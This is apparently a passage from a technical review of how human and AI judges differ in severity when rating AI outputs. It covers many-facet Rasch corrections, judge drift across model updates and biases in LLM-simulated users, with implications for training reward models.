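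Judges that agree on how to rank answers in one field can disagree in another. In the same study, judges compared pairs of answers from the untrained and trained models without a rubric. On science questions, among the pairs where each judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were longer and more complete, and for DeepSeek the added completeness apparently outweighed the added length. Adjusting for strictness would not reconcile these two judges, because they prefer different kinds of answers.

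### Estimating severity

Educational testing has long had to deal with examiners who mark the same essay differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of its standard tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI output. The model assumes that

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability that a particular rater gives an output rating k, and the other symbols are quantities that the model estimates from the data:

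- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks may be harder to get for coverage than for coherence.
- ρ is the rater's severity, which is positive for a strict rater and negative for a lenient one.
- τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving from rating k − 1 to rating k. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate it separately for each rater, so that it also shows who avoids the ends of the scale.

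The two ratings are equally likely when θ = δ + ρ + τ_k. That sum is the rater's threshold, on a scale of estimated quality instead of true return. The threshold is soft, meaning that the higher rating gradually becomes more likely relative to the lower one as θ increases, whereas an error-free simulated rater switches ratings exactly at its threshold. For example, suppose δ and τ are 0 and an output has a quality of θ = 0.5. On a two-class scale, a lenient rater with ρ = −1 calls the output good 82% of the time, and a strict rater with ρ = 1 calls it good 38% of the time.

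The estimates require overlap between raters. If two raters share no outputs and no chain of other raters connects them, adding the same amount to one rater's ρ and to the θ of every output that rater scored leaves every probability unchanged. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether a rater is strict or just got poor outputs.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used ratings from 15 trained people who had scored summaries of news articles by 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four seven-point scales. A system named T5 came first in the raw averages. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been rated by a person who scored severely and tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

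The researchers call their result a proof of concept, and the caution is warranted. They fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a version that covered all the sources at once. The zero point of each fit is a convention, so average quality cannot be compared across sources without a link between the fits, and the paper does not describe one.

The same model could correct ratings before a reward model learns from them:

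1. Give all the raters, human or AI, some of the same segments.
2. Fit the severity model to all the ratings.
3. Replace each segment's ratings with its estimated quality, or with the rating that a rater of average severity would most likely give it.
4. Train the reward model on the corrected values.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish only compared systems and did not test whether step 4 improves an agent. The correction should help most when ratings come from several raters. In the earlier example of a lenient and a strict rater, shared segments would have revealed both standards, and the learner would no longer rank returns of 12 and 18 above 25 and 31. It still would not learn the right order, because "above 10" and "below 40" are compatible with any order of these returns. With only one rater, subtracting a constant severity from every rating changes no comparison.

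The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same from the first item to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises both assumptions. The second would be false for a rater who becomes stricter as the agent improves.

### Judges whose standard moves

An AI judge's severity can change when its provider replaces the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most and least severe judges were 219 points apart on the same essays, although each judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider and found that severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points.

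Such an update in the middle of a training run would have the same effect as pooling two raters who saw different segments. Sunkavalli proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of essays. A set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the offset, which is the error that calibration can remove, but not the judge's disagreements about particular essays. Averaging several scores from the same judge made them more stable but not much more accurate.

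### Instructions that change the standard by accident

Researchers who simulate people with language models often describe a character in the prompt. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait meant to control only how much a simulated user does can also change how demanding that user is. The simulated users browsed recommended films or music albums, four per page, and decided after each page whether to continue. The prompt described each user's tastes and how active the user was.

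The researchers changed only the activity trait of low-activity users, from low to high. With one simulator, Agent4Rec, these users looked at an average of 3.1 pages of films instead of 1.0, and their reported satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 7.4. They also accepted more items that did not fit their described tastes.

Satisfaction still rose with longer browsing, from 3.1 to 6.5, in a harder version of the test where only 2 of the 20 films suited the user and both were on the first page. Further browsing could only turn up poor matches, so the rise is unlikely to come from the user finding more films to like. The active users watched about 40% of what they saw over nearly four pages, or roughly six films, of which at most two suited them.

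Real users show the opposite pattern. In a large collection of film ratings, people who rated more films gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37. For music albums the correlation was only −0.07, too weak to infer much about any individual. These figures also compare different people, while the simulation changed one trait of the same user. Active viewers might give lower ratings because they have already seen the films they were most likely to enjoy, rather than because activity makes them stricter.

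To address this, Kim, Kim and colleagues gave the simulator an explicit standard. The program uses each user's history to calculate how well a page normally matches that user's favourite categories, then labels every new page as above, near or below that level. The user has to leave after two consecutive pages below it. This reduced both the excess browsing and the inflated satisfaction, but it again relies on a threshold that the experimenter computes, much like those in a simulated rater built on returns. Doubling the number of ratings from a return-based rater doesn't change its thresholds, whereas prompting a language model to give more ratings may also make it more lenient.

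### Checking a judge without a true reward

The medical studies have no equivalent of the true return. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians who had judged the same answers. The model's agreement with the physicians was 0.62, while the average physician scored 0.65 on the same measure. This supports using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge, but it doesn't settle whether the untrained model deserved 54.1 or 33.7, because the physicians also disagreed with one another and the study doesn't report a comparison between GPT-5.6-luna and physicians.

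The choice of criteria can matter as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek as the judge, training on the standard rubric reward raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' general criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Because there is no known reward to compare the two scores against, someone has to decide which criteria matter more.

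Severity models can't substitute for a true reward, because they measure raters only against each other. If every judge overrates long answers, the model attributes the excess to the quality of those answers and identifies no judge as severe or lenient. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human and AI raters, which avoids mixing the groups but gives each its own zero point. A severity of 0.5 in one group then can't be compared with 0.5 in the other unless something else links the two scales.

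Tasks with a measurable outcome allow a more direct test. An experimenter could show a vision-language model a drawer at a hundred known positions, ask for a rating each time and find where the rating changes from "average" to "good". This would give the model's threshold for drawers under that prompt, but the result might not hold for a task such as folding laundry, where nobody has a measure of success and AI ratings would be most useful.
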